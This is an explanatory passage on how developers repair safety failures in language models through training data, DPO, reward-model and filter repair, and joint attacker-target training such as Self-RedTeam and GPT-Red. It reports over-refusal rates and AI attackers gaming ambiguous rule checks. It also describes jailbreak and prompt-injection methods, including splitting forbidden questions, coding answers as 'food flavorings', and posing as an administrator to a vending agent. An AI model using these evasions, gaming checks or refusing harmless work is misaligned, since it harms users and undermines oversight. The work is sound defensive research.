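Under this rule, the target usually trains on its good answers to prompts similar to the ones it failed on, rather than on the failed prompts themselves. The researchers made two exceptions when they had too few good answers. In the first round, they also collected answers that the target wrote when instructed to be careful. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt, so the target could learn from a good answer to a prompt it had failed on before.

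Lower thresholds gave the researchers more training examples but worse ones, and the target model's performance did not improve steadily as the number of examples grew.

#### How much safer the target became

After four rounds, the share of unsafe answers to the researchers' own test prompts had fallen by 84.7%, as measured by the safety reward model. Human judges found a smaller improvement.

| Test prompts | Judge | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Reduction |
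|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own | Reward model | 31.4% | 4.8% | 84.7% |
| Researchers' own | People | 17.2% | 8.0% | 53.7% |
| Anthropic's | Reward model | 26.7% | 6.9% | 74% |
| Anthropic's | People | 12.1% | 4.9% | 60% |

The researchers used the same reward model to select the training data and to measure the result. Its ratings were stricter than people's before the training, but more lenient than people's afterwards on the researchers' own prompts. The target model had probably learned to give some answers that the reward model rated as safe but people still found unsafe. The human ratings are therefore the better estimate, and by those ratings the share of unsafe answers still fell by more than half.

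More than half of the measured improvement came in the first round. The researchers stopped after the fourth round because it had become hard to collect enough training data. By then, only about 10% of the attacker's new prompts still drew unsafe answers, but people still judged the target less safe than Llama 2-Chat-70b, which had gone through extensive human red-teaming. Its rate of unsafe answers on the researchers' prompts was 4.2%.

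The target's helpfulness fell by 3–4% between the first and fourth rounds on one set of ordinary requests, and barely changed on another. But neither set was designed to include harmless requests that look like attacks, the kind a model is most likely to refuse by mistake.

### Harmless requests that look like attacks

If every role play in the training data comes with a refusal, a model can get all the training examples right by refusing role plays, whatever the request. Adding harmless role plays with helpful answers removes this shortcut.

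Jiang and colleagues built a training dataset called WildJailbreak around this idea. It contains about 262,000 prompts with responses, divided into four types.

| | Harmful, with a refusal | Harmless, with an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | 50,050 direct requests for harmful content | 50,050 requests that use alarming words or sensitive topics |
| **Disguised** | 82,728 harmful requests rewritten with two to seven tricks from real chats | 78,706 harmless requests rewritten in the same way |

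One harmless prompt asks why left-handed people might face discrimination at work, but disguises the question with code words, an imaginary scenario and a claim that the AI no longer has to follow its earlier rules. A good model should still answer the question.

Language models wrote most of the data. GPT-4 wrote the plain requests, and GPT-3.5 wrote the refusals and the answers. Each disguised harmful prompt received the same refusal as its plain version, so the training taught the model to respond the same way with or without the disguise.

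The researchers then trained several versions of Llama 2 7B, each on the same general training data, with refusals removed, plus a different part of WildJailbreak.

| Added training data | Plain harmful requests that worked | Disguised harmful requests that worked | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
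| Harmful only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

Training only on harmful requests made the model refuse more than half of the disguised harmless ones. When the training data included both harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and disguised form, over-refusal almost disappeared and disguised attacks still rarely worked. The model needed the disguised examples because training on plain requests did little to protect it against disguised attacks.

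The over-refusal test had only 250 prompts, which came from the same process as the training data. On XSTest, which uses plain, harmless requests that sound dangerous, the lookalikes made little difference. The model trained on all four types refused 8.8% of these requests, compared with 10.0% for the model trained only on harmful requests and 8.4% for the model trained without any of the added data.

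#### A harder case

Gupta and colleagues got a less favourable result when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. They trained it on half of the requests it sometimes failed, chosen either at random or for having the highest failure rates. They then repeated the training with one similar but harmless request for every harmful one.

| Training data | Attacks that worked | Harmless lookalikes refused |
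|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% |
| Hardest half and lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Random half and lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% |

Adding lookalikes greatly reduced over-refusal, but the models still refused more of the harmless requests than before. A control model trained on ordinary requests refused 32.4% of the lookalikes, so most of the increase in refusals by the models trained without lookalikes came from the harmful examples. The training sets, with about 1,200 harmful requests and the same number of lookalikes, were far smaller than those of Jiang and colleagues, which may explain some of the difference between the studies.

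Choosing the hardest requests made the model safer when the training included lookalikes, but also increased over-refusal. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, showed the same trade-off. Selecting failures by how often they recur therefore trades helpfulness for safety.

### Writing repair data from one failure

The methods described so far choose from a large collection of prompts. A3, or "Automated Alignment Agent", is an AI agent that instead starts with a single reported failure and writes its own training data. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) developed it in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

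The agent first proposes a hypothesis about what triggered the failure. It then creates new hypotheses by changing one or two features of an existing one, such as the topic or conversation structure. For each hypothesis, a tool writes 20 queries that should cause the failure and 20 harmless counterparts. The agent chooses what to try next based on how often the target model fails on the first group and overreacts to the second. Ten rounds produce roughly 50 to 60 hypotheses.

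The agent sets aside some of the most unusual hypotheses for testing and trains the target on examples from the rest. It adjusts the mix of harmful, harmless and general examples over several training runs. The goal is to get the failure rate below 5% without lowering scores on general ability tests by more than 1%, while keeping overreactions as rare as possible.

One of the reported failures was *sycophancy*, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. The harmless counterparts were conversations in which the user was right to correct the model. Without them, the model could have learned to reject every correction.

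The main target was Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct. On held-out hypotheses about sycophancy, the repaired model failed 5.3% of the time and wrongly resisted 1.1% of valid corrections. On a sycophancy test by other researchers, its failure rate fell from 68% to 42%, so the repair only partly carried over to that test. Its scores on general ability tests hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which generated ten times as many prompts as needed and kept the 10% that drew the worst responses. In the held-out test, the model trained this way failed 12.7% of the time on prompts that combine several jailbreaks. Selecting the worst cases may not be the cause, because the simpler method also lacked A3's adaptive search and adjustments to the training mix.

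A3 did less well on Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, which easily lost its general abilities during training. The agent used general examples for 85% of the data to prevent this, and the sycophancy rate fell by little more than 2 percentage points.

Later in 2026, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let Claude propose training methods as well as data for ten kinds of failure. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude was not allowed to transfer its own alignment directly into the target model. Otherwise, the target might have improved just by copying Claude, and the researchers would have learned little about Claude's ability to find a repair. A second agent read every proposed method before Claude could run it.

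A repair can also exceed an over-refusal limit on new requests. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) asked GPT 6.1 Sol to repair a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B that had lost its tendency to refuse. GPT wrote synthetic conversations and tested each repair on 338 questions. An acceptable repair could raise the refusal rate on harmless requests by at most five percentage points. On a separate set of 337 questions, graders found harmful help in 1 of 663 judgements, down from 470 before the repair. But the refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 0% to 7.2%, above the limit.

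## What is trained on the corrected examples?

Developers can use corrected examples to repair three parts of an AI system. They can train the target model to write better answers. If a reward model scores those answers during training, they can train it to score them more accurately. They can also train a filter, a separate classifier that blocks harmful requests or responses, without changing the target model.

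In the refund record, a shop's assistant promised a 90-day refund because "a member of staff agreed". The corrected example could train the assistant to state the 30-day rule, the reward model to give the false promise a lower score, or a filter to block it before the customer sees it.

### Imitating a corrected response

In supervised training, the target model learns to imitate the corrected response. Let x be the prompt, y⁺ the corrected response and π(y | x) the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Training tries to reduce a number called the *loss*, which for one example is

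supervised loss = −log π(y⁺ | x)

where log is the natural logarithm. The model writes one token at a time, so π(y⁺ | x) is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the response. If a three-token reply has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole reply has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02. Raising the middle probability to 0.8 reduces the loss to 0.55.

The bad response doesn't appear in this formula. It usually becomes less likely, but only because the probabilities of all possible responses have to add up to 1. The formula also covers only prompts in the training data, so it doesn't stop the assistant from reciting the refund rule to a customer who asks about delivery. The model also learns to copy everything in the reply, including its style and any mistakes.

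The source of the replies therefore matters. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) used several public safety datasets to train models that reason in writing before they answer. One dataset, SafeChain, lowered Qwen3-8B's safety score on a set of harmful questions from 0.73 to 0.49. Another, STAR-1, raised the score of a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39, but an IBM model's by only 0.02. DeepSeek-R1 had written STAR-1's replies, which probably made them easier for the model derived from it to learn from.

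Letting the target model write the replies avoids this mismatch. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model refused when plain but answered when disguised. They then trained the model to respond to each disguised request with its own refusal of the plain version. If the developer's policy changes, an updated model can write new replies to keep the training data current.

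On one set of harmful requests, this reduced the attack success rate against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the repaired model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful. A variant that matched the model's internal computations on the two prompts, instead of its replies, answered 88.3% of these harmless requests but stopped far fewer attacks. The researchers had left harmless lookalikes out of the training data to compare the methods in isolation, and expected that adding some would reduce over-refusal.

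### Learning from a pair of responses

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses the bad response as well as the good one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the loss for one pair as

DPO loss = −log σ( β·[ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] )

Here y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one. The fixed reference model π₀ is usually a copy of the target from before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each logarithm measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. The setting β controls how close the model stays to the reference. A larger β keeps it closer, because a smaller change in the probabilities is then enough to lower the loss.

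Suppose that y⁺ states the 30-day rule, y⁻ promises 90 days and β is 0.1.

| | Log ratio, chosen | Log ratio, rejected | β × difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Both fall | −3 | −8 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

In the middle row, the correct reply has become about 7 times as likely as before and the false promise about a twentieth as likely, which is what the developer wants. In the bottom row, the correct reply is only a twentieth as likely as before, but the loss is the same because the gap between the two log ratios is still 5. DPO trains the model to widen this gap. It doesn't require the chosen response to become more likely, and when both responses lose probability, it doesn't control which other responses gain it.

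Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that DPO can undo safety training even when it is used to teach a model to refuse. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The refusal rate of a smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

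Both models had already refused most of the requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals. Training lowered the probability of the rejected refusal, but it also lowered the probability of the chosen one, and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers. Training a small model to prefer "No" to "Never" had the same effect. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" became more likely.

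To find the pairs responsible, they calculated a similarity score from the model's internal representations:

similarity = h⁺·h⁻ − h⁺·h⁺

where h⁺ is the sum of the vectors that the model computes while processing the chosen response, h⁻ is the same for the rejected response, and the dot is the inner product, which is larger when two vectors point the same way. Pairs of two refusals tended to score high. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (adjusted for length) prevented the fall in refusals. It also raised refusal rates more than keeping all the pairs and adding a supervised loss did. A developer who builds pairs from red-teaming records should therefore pair each failure with a clearly different response, not with a slightly worse refusal.

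### Learning from a score

When a reward model scores the target's new responses, reinforcement learning tries to

maximise E[ r(x, y) − β·log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

where E is the average over the training prompts x and the model's own responses y, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. The second term is the same kind of penalty that keeps an attacker's prompts natural. Here it keeps the target close to the reference model π₀, and β sets its strength.

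Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from this formula. Like the best attacker, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β·log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so preference pairs can train the target without a separate reward model.

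The formula also shows how much the result depends on the reward model. In 20 repeats of the refund request, the assistant stated the correct rule 12 times (60%). Suppose the reward model scores correct replies 1 and false promises 0, and β is 0.5. The best possible model would then be correct about 92% of the time. If the reward model reversed the scores, the best possible model would be correct only 17% of the time, even though the average reward would still have risen during training.

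Reinforcement learning does not constrain anything the reward model fails to measure. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the reward kept rising after the true quality of the answers had begun to fall. The penalty was still within its limit, so the usual training charts did not show the decline, and only a separate evaluation could reveal it.

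### Comparing the methods

Jia and colleagues compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on the same STAR-1 prompts. The safety score below is the share of risky requests the model refused. The other column is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Model and training | Safety score | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 descendant, before | 26% | 49.2% |
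| Supervised | 59% | 47.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 66% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 40% | 59.5% |
| Supervised | 51% | 59.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58% | 58.3% |

Reinforcement learning made both models safer than supervised training did, but it preserved scientific ability better in only one of them. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, and the study did not test for over-refusal. It also did not include targeted attacks.

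Comparisons between supervised training and DPO conflict. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that supervised training on refusals protected better against jailbreaks than DPO but reduced general ability more. Irpan and colleagues found that DPO often stopped at least as many jailbreaks as supervised training on the model's own replies, but reduced helpfulness more. In *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025), DPO beat supervised training in only one of four tests with adaptive attacks. The protection also may not last. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), DPO gave the strongest protection of the methods compared, but attack success rose by an average of 27 percentage points after further training on harmless data. These studies used different models and data, so developers would need to test the methods on their own model.

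Which parameters are trained also matters. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* recommends LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. With LoRA, training only on refusals nearly eliminated unseen jailbreaks and had little effect on general ability. But LoRA doesn't prevent over-refusal, which still occurred when Gupta and colleagues used it to train only on disguised harmful requests.

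### When the reward model fails too

If the reward model gives high scores to the target model's harmful answers, reinforcement learning can reinforce the failure it was supposed to correct. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) searched for these joint failures and repaired both models. Their target was Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and the reward model had 4 billion parameters.

The search works as follows:

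1. An attacker model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a prompt. It also writes a harmful response and a safe one.
2. The target answers the prompt, and a judge rates the answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (extremely harmful).
3. The reward model scores the attacker's two responses, which shows whether it can recognise harm that the target didn't write.
4. If the attack works, the algorithm becomes more likely to choose the same components, and others in the same categories, again.

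The weight increase in step 4 depends on both the target and the reward model. A component's weight is multiplied by up to 1.2 if the target's answer is as harmful as possible, and by up to 1.4 if the reward model also gives that answer a high score, so the search moves towards prompts where both models fail. A cap stops any one component from dominating.

The results determine what to repair.

| Target's answer | Reward model | What needs repair |
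|---|---|---|
| Safe | Scores the attacker's harmful response highly | Reward model |
| Harmful | Gives it a low score | Target |
| Harmful | Gives it a high score | Both |

Liang and colleagues repaired the reward model first, because its scores would guide the target's training. They used pairs of safe and harmful responses and the standard loss for reward models,

reward-model loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

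which falls as the safe response's score rises above the harmful one's. They then trained the target with reinforcement learning on the prompts that had made it fail. For each prompt, the target wrote four answers, and training favoured those that the repaired reward model scored above the others. Both stages also included general examples and harmless requests that are easy to refuse by mistake.

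| Training | Safe on StrongREJECT | Safe on HarmBench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 79% | 75% | 7% |
| ARES data, target only | 94% | 86% | 9% |
| General safety data, both models | 94% | 88% | 9% |
| ARES data, both models | 97% | 95% | 10% |

StrongREJECT, like HarmBench, is a public set of harmful requests. Repairing only the target still helped, though the flawed reward model limited the improvement. The target-only version used 3,000 attack prompts and the full version used 4,000, but this difference probably doesn't explain the gap in results, because repairing both models with 2,000 examples had already made 91% of HarmBench answers safe.

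The reward model improved most on a set of adversarial requests, where its accuracy rose from 78.7% to 94.8%. Its accuracy at recognising that a harmless request deserves an answer fell slightly, from 95.2% to 93.4%. When the researchers left out the harmless requests that are easily refused, the target wrongly refused 19% of harmless test requests instead of 10%.

After the repair, the attacker searched again and found failures in 4.3% of attempts, down from 63.5%. The second search used the same kinds of attack as the first and did not cover long conversations, tool use or strings found with gradients.

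### Repairing a filter

Retraining a target model takes time and can damage its other abilities, but a developer can update a filter separately. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested how quickly a filter could learn to block a new kind of jailbreak.

Researchers took one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model summarised each example's strategy and wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks with different harmful goals. They then trained a filter, Llama Guard 2, on these attacks and on ordinary user requests, and adjusted its threshold so that it would refuse about as many harmless requests as before.

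Averaged over three target models, the filter reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and of modified attacks by 93.6%. One modified attack used a request in Morse code when the earlier example had used a different code. Across both tests, 12% of attacks still worked without the generated examples, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Another method, which wrote text-matching rules, did well on familiar attacks but much worse on modified ones.

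Rapid response only works if someone notices the first successful attack and the developer acts before that attack does serious damage, so it is a poor defence where one harmful answer could be catastrophic. Attackers who know how the filter learns might also design attacks to evade it.

### Changing the design of a filter

Adding more examples cannot fix some failures, because the filter doesn't have access to the information it needs. Red-teamers found this kind of failure in Anthropic's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

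*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original system. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and used language models to generate training examples from it for two classifiers. Automated red-teaming added more attacks. One classifier checked the user's input, and the other checked the model's output token by token so that it could stop a harmful answer partway through.

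183 active red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours testing a prototype for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None succeeded, but the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power.

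One apparent success against the prototype came from a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier would not have helped, because it had correctly flagged the answer.

Anthropic's announcement of the system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), also reports on a week-long public test in February 2025. The 339 participants who passed at least one of eight levels together spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four people or teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Successful methods included ciphers and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words.

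*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general weaknesses that further testing revealed. Attackers could split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, for example by spreading it across a computer program, and ask the model to put them together. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings".

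More data was not enough because the classifier saw only the model's output. A sentence about mixing food flavourings may be part of a recipe or a coded instruction for making a weapon. Without the user's request, the classifier cannot tell these apart, so training it to block the sentence would also block real recipes.

In January 2026, Anthropic therefore described a new design with an *exchange classifier*, which judges the output together with the input. Human red-teamers tested both the old and new systems for high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the old system and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, or about half the rate. This is weak evidence on its own because the counts are so small. At the old rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, and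 two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance.

The exchange classifier also needed 50% more computing power than the old filters. To reduce this, the researchers used a classifier that needs little computing power to check all traffic, and sent only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of the total, to a more accurate one. A false alarm from the first classifier therefore leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

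In the final version, the first check is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the target model already computes as it writes. Running it takes almost no extra compute. The probe tends to make different mistakes from the separate classifier, so averaging their scores catches more attacks than using either alone.

Each of the probe's training labels marks a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but a harmful answer may begin with a harmless sentence. If harmless answers also begin with that sentence, an ordinary loss trains the probe to make an uncertain prediction about it. The researchers therefore changed the loss to give more weight to the points where the probe predicted harm most confidently. The probe could then classify the opening as harmless until harmful content appeared, and the loss heavily penalised confident false alarms.

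| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The three newer systems together had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement than any one of them provides alone. But the red-teaming questions and rewards changed between some of the tests, so the rates are not exactly comparable.

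Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It also describes the system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The table shows a smaller drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%, because its baseline is a more recent version of the old design.

Red-teamers attacked the final system about 198,000 times over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The two-stage system's bounty programme had also produced no universal jailbreak that matched an unprotected model's level of detail, but expert red-teamers outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

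## What happens when attacker and target are trained together?

A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as the target model learns from it. OpenAI argues in its paper on GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming model, that a model can learn to resist the limited number of patterns in the set while staying vulnerable to attackers who change approach. The developer can collect new attacks and train again, but training changes the model, so each set reflects the weaknesses of an earlier version.

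Training an attacker against a target that never changes can also make its attacks less varied. In experiments for Self-RedTeam, a training method from 2025, 86% of the attacks produced this way used the same tactic. When the target was learning too, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks.

Several research groups have therefore trained the attacker and target together, so that each has to respond to the other's latest behaviour. MART, an early version of this, trained them in alternating rounds, with both models learning by imitation. Newer methods use reinforcement learning.

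### A two-player game

Let A be the attacker's strategy for writing a prompt x, and T the target's strategy for writing a response y. A judge gives the response a score r(x, y), which is −1 if the response is unsafe and 0 or more if it is safe. The joint problem is

min over A, max over T of E[ r(x, y) ]

where E is the average over the prompts that A writes and the responses that T gives. The target tries to raise this average and the attacker tries to lower it. Because one side's gain is the other's loss, the game is called *zero-sum*.

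A pair of strategies is at a *Nash equilibrium* if neither side could do better by changing its own strategy alone. The Self-RedTeam paper proves that at an equilibrium of this game, the target responds safely to every prompt. Suppose the target responded unsafely to some prompt at equilibrium. The attacker could send only that prompt and bring the target's average score down to −1, so at equilibrium the average must already be that low. But the target could score at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption that the pair was at equilibrium.

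### What the guarantee depends on

The Self-RedTeam paper acknowledges that the proof describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training will reach one. Training can cycle instead. Suppose a shop's AI assistant forgets how to handle false claims about staff whenever it learns to ignore instructions hidden in product reviews. The attacker can switch tricks after every update, and neither model settles into a stable strategy.

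The guarantee also covers only attacks that the attacker can produce. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites one request in one message, so an equilibrium with this attacker would not guarantee safe responses to an attack spread over several messages.

Finally, "safe" in the proof means that the judge scored the response as safe. If the judge passes a certain kind of harmful answer, the attacker gets no reward for provoking it and the target isn't penalized for giving it. *Jev-as-a-Reward*, discussed earlier, found this kind of blind spot in real judges. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) describes a method that trains the judge along with the other two models, which could help the judge keep up with new attacks. But if the judge gets worse, the other two models will be trained on its wrong scores, so someone still has to check it against outside labels.

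The proof also has a narrower gap, because it assumes the target always gives the same response to a given prompt, while real models vary their answers. Suppose that harmful answers score -1, refusals score 0 and helpful safe answers score 1. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 10% of the time and a helpful safe one 90% of the time has an average score of 0.8. An attacker trained to minimise the average score does better with a prompt that the target always refuses, so the 10% failure could remain at equilibrium.

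### Self-RedTeam in practice

In Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and target. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the target answers the rewritten version. WildGuard, a judge model with 7 billion parameters, labels the result, and reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles. Half of the original requests are harmless, so the target can't succeed by refusing everything. A penalty discourages the attacker from changing what the request is about. The full method also trains the model to imitate ordinary helpful answers, because its ability to follow instructions fell sharply in some tests without this training.

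The developers compared this with training the target on fixed attacks. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5-14B.

| Test | Before | Fixed attacks | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, disguised requests | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench, disguised requests | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| "Do Anything Now" role plays | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |

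Joint training did better on three of the four tests and about the same on the fourth. The largest gain was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain requests used in training, so that test is not fully independent of the training data.

The results also show that training remained far from the equilibrium in the proof. Late in training, the target gave harmless responses to nearly all of its own attacker's prompts, yet more than a third of WildJailbreak's disguised requests still worked. X-Teaming, an attack that plans over several messages, succeeded on 66% of its goals, down from 76%. This improvement was probably small partly because Self-RedTeam's attacker never used that form of attack.

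Some of the method's largest relative improvements are on requests that were already easy to refuse. On WildGuardTest's plain harmful requests, for example, the failure rate of Llama-3.1-8B fell by 95%, but only from 6.3% to 0.3%.

### GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, applies joint training on a much larger scale and focuses on prompt injection. It started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Its training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models and is the largest safety training run any developer has documented.

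Each training iteration has seven steps:

1. The algorithm picks a task, consisting of a conversation and some files, and a target model to carry it out.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the output of one tool. It also gives the attacker a goal, such as making the target send a secret key to an outside server, and some information about the task, such as the user's last message.
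3. The attacker drafts an attack, tries it on the target, reads the result and revises. When it is satisfied, it submits one final attack, and the algorithm discards the practice attempts.
4. The algorithm checks that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns a reward of 0.
5. The algorithm inserts the attack in the chosen place, and the target continues its task from there.
6. The algorithm scores both sides, checking whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the target finished the user's task.
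7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the target.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a printable agenda for a children's flag-football camp. The target searches the web, and the attacker has altered the search output so that it appears to require a payment instruction naming the attacker's bank account. GPT-5.1 copied the instruction into the agenda, but GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, recognised it as malicious and ignored it.

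#### Why some attacks earn nothing

A real attacker might control a web page that the target visits, but not the search tool or the user's settings. Without the check in step 4, the attacker could earn rewards by changing things that no outsider could reach, and the target would train on attacks that could never happen. OpenAI therefore let the attacker alter only one tool response or a few unprotected files, and sometimes limited the attack's length or format. Programs and language models enforced these rules.

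Jailbreak training had two additional filters. One rejected prompts that already contained the forbidden content and asked for something like a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new. The other rejected prompts that did not look like something a user would write.

These checks don't remove every loophole. In some tasks, a program decides whether the target has broken a rule, and OpenAI's attackers often exploited ambiguous rules. One rule banned symbols and pictograms, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program counted the characters as a violation. Training on such cases may teach the target to satisfy a badly written rule rather than to resist manipulation.

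#### When both sides can lose

The target earns its reward for finishing the user's task as well as for resisting the attack, so both sides can lose. For example, if the target ignores the planted instruction but never produces the agenda, both the attacker and the target have failed. This means the game is no longer zero-sum, so the proof about equilibrium doesn't directly apply to it.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) does not assume that the game between attacker and target is zero-sum. Its method, AdvGame, trains the attacker and target as separate models and has the judge compare pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one alone. Comparisons may be more reliable because the judge only has to pick the better of two answers.

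#### Why GPT-Red trains against many targets

In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI found that adding more targets, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, pushed the attacker to look for each model's weaknesses. In one test, researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed models and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks did not transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each model instead of relying on one attack that worked on all of them.

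OpenAI also ran smaller experiments to check whether joint training helped. The attacker's success rate rose as it discovered a strategy, then fell as the target learned to resist it. Later versions of the attacker were generally better than earlier ones against both old and new versions of the target, so the attacker wasn't just cycling through the same strategies. Targets trained with a learning attacker also became more resistant to held-out attacks than targets trained with an unchanging attacker, even when the unchanging attacker could practise on the target before submitting.

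#### How strong is the attacker?

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's announcement.

Some of that gap comes from the attacker's tools. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target and revise them. GPT-Red used the same tools even more effectively. OpenAI cautions that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, since people may think of new scenarios or classes of attack that it would not.

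GPT-Red also attacked a working AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also made the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

#### How much safer is the target?

OpenAI has used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6, it finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for the new model. GPT-5.6 therefore benefited from an attacker trained against changing targets, without being one of those targets.

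On OpenAI's hardest direct prompt-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. (In a direct injection, the attack is in a chat message and tries to override higher-priority instructions, such as the developer's.) This ratio doesn't show how many failures remain. The other results vary widely, depending on who wrote the attacks and how much of the test was new to the model.

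| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections, all attempts | GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Text that imitates the target's own reasoning | An attacker trained to specialise in this trick | 4.1% |
| Competition scenarios, with new attacks | GPT-Red | Below 4% |
| The strongest attacks, and unfamiliar tasks | Mainly GPT-Red | 11% to almost 50% |
| Competition scenarios, with the original attacks | People | 0% |

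The 0.05% rate is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including weak ones. The test environments were held out, but GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from this same attacker. The second row shows a large improvement on one trick, since GPT-5.1 failed on 94.8% of those attacks, but OpenAI already knew about that trick too.

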